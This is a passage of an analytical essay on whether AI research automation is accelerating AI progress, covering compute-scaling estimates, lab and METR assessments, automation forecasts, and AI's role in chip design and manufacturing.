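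A rough calculation supports gw. It assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute removes a tenth of the avoidable loss. If all of the loss is avoidable, cutting it from 0.90 to 0.76 takes a 40-fold increase. If a loss of 0.4 is unavoidable, because nobody could predict the code any better, it takes about a 1,300-fold increase. Recent trends in budgets, chips and methods imply that effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, or about 1,000-fold in the two and a half years from GPT-4o to November 2026. Ordinary growth that arrived late could therefore account for most or all of the fall. But the result depends heavily on the size of the unavoidable loss, which OpenAI says it does not know.

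Measurement problems seem less likely to explain the bend. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the early scores but would not by itself create a corner in 2026. Ord suspected an artifact in the curve's shape, and the sample of code is small. But Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same sample, with the same tokens, and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Testing on code limits what the curve can show, because better code in the training data would lower this loss even if the model learned little else.

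Nobody has shown that AI research labor caused the bend. OpenAI, which has the most information, attributes only a smaller part of it to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because something similar happened in mathematics once the models were good enough. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments. A mathematician can start checking a promising idea at once, whereas a researcher with a new training method has to compete for chips to test it.

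### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Even if METR is right about Anthropic, a doubling that began in October 2025 is a single bend in the curve. A self-reinforcing process would produce further increases, but the data are too recent to show them clearly. A new model has to enter daily use before it can affect research, and the results of that research appear only in models trained later. One year allows perhaps one or two such rounds. METR did see hints that some growth rates had recently risen again.

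It also looked for obstacles that might stop the process within twelve months, such as shortages of training data, computing power for experiments or ideas for better algorithms. It found none that seemed serious. But its assessment of the obstacles changed several times as new information came in, and Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

One experiment suggests that machines may not need brilliant ideas to speed up their own development. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on selected pairings. Over that period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Filtering and rewriting text is laborious, but the results are fairly easy to test, so agents may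 be able to speed up this work before they can invent a new architecture. However, the largest of these models used only 10¹⁹ operations, and some recipe improvements help mainly at larger scale.

Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all the research differ by years, even among people who accept the same trends. Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected near-full automation by the end of 2027. In February 2026, before those figures existed, Kwa used a simple eight-parameter model and projected 99 percent automation in about 2032. Kwa's date would put the decisive change close to when the futurists of 2000 expected it, though for different reasons.

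### AI in the design and manufacture of chips

All the accelerations so far are in software, while Kurzweil's plot tracks hardware. Machines have contributed to chip design for several years. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that a learning program could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google used the program for its AI chips. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and found that older techniques often did better. Google objected that the test had skipped an important stage of training.

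In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by trying many variations. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip. It also sped up an important part of the code that trains the company's Gemini models by 23 percent, but this shortened overall training time by only 1 percent.

In chip manufacturing, AI helps with the enormous calculations needed to design the masks that print circuits onto silicon. Nvidia announced in 2024 that the chipmaker TSMC was starting to use Nvidia's software for this work and that generative AI had doubled the software's speed. But faster calculation does not add factories or make a printing machine expose more wafers per hour.

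No effect on the price of computing is visible yet. Epoch's series on AI chips ends at the end of 2025, just after Anthropic's acceleration began. A new chip usually takes two years or more to go from first design to sale, so chips developed with substantial help from the AI agents of 2026 would reach buyers in about 2028 at the earliest.

Before then, faster progress in software could temporarily slow the growth of computing per dollar. If better algorithms make each chip more valuable, developers will bid up chip prices, because factories cannot quickly expand supply. In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* treated rising computing prices as one possible sign that AI progress was accelerating.
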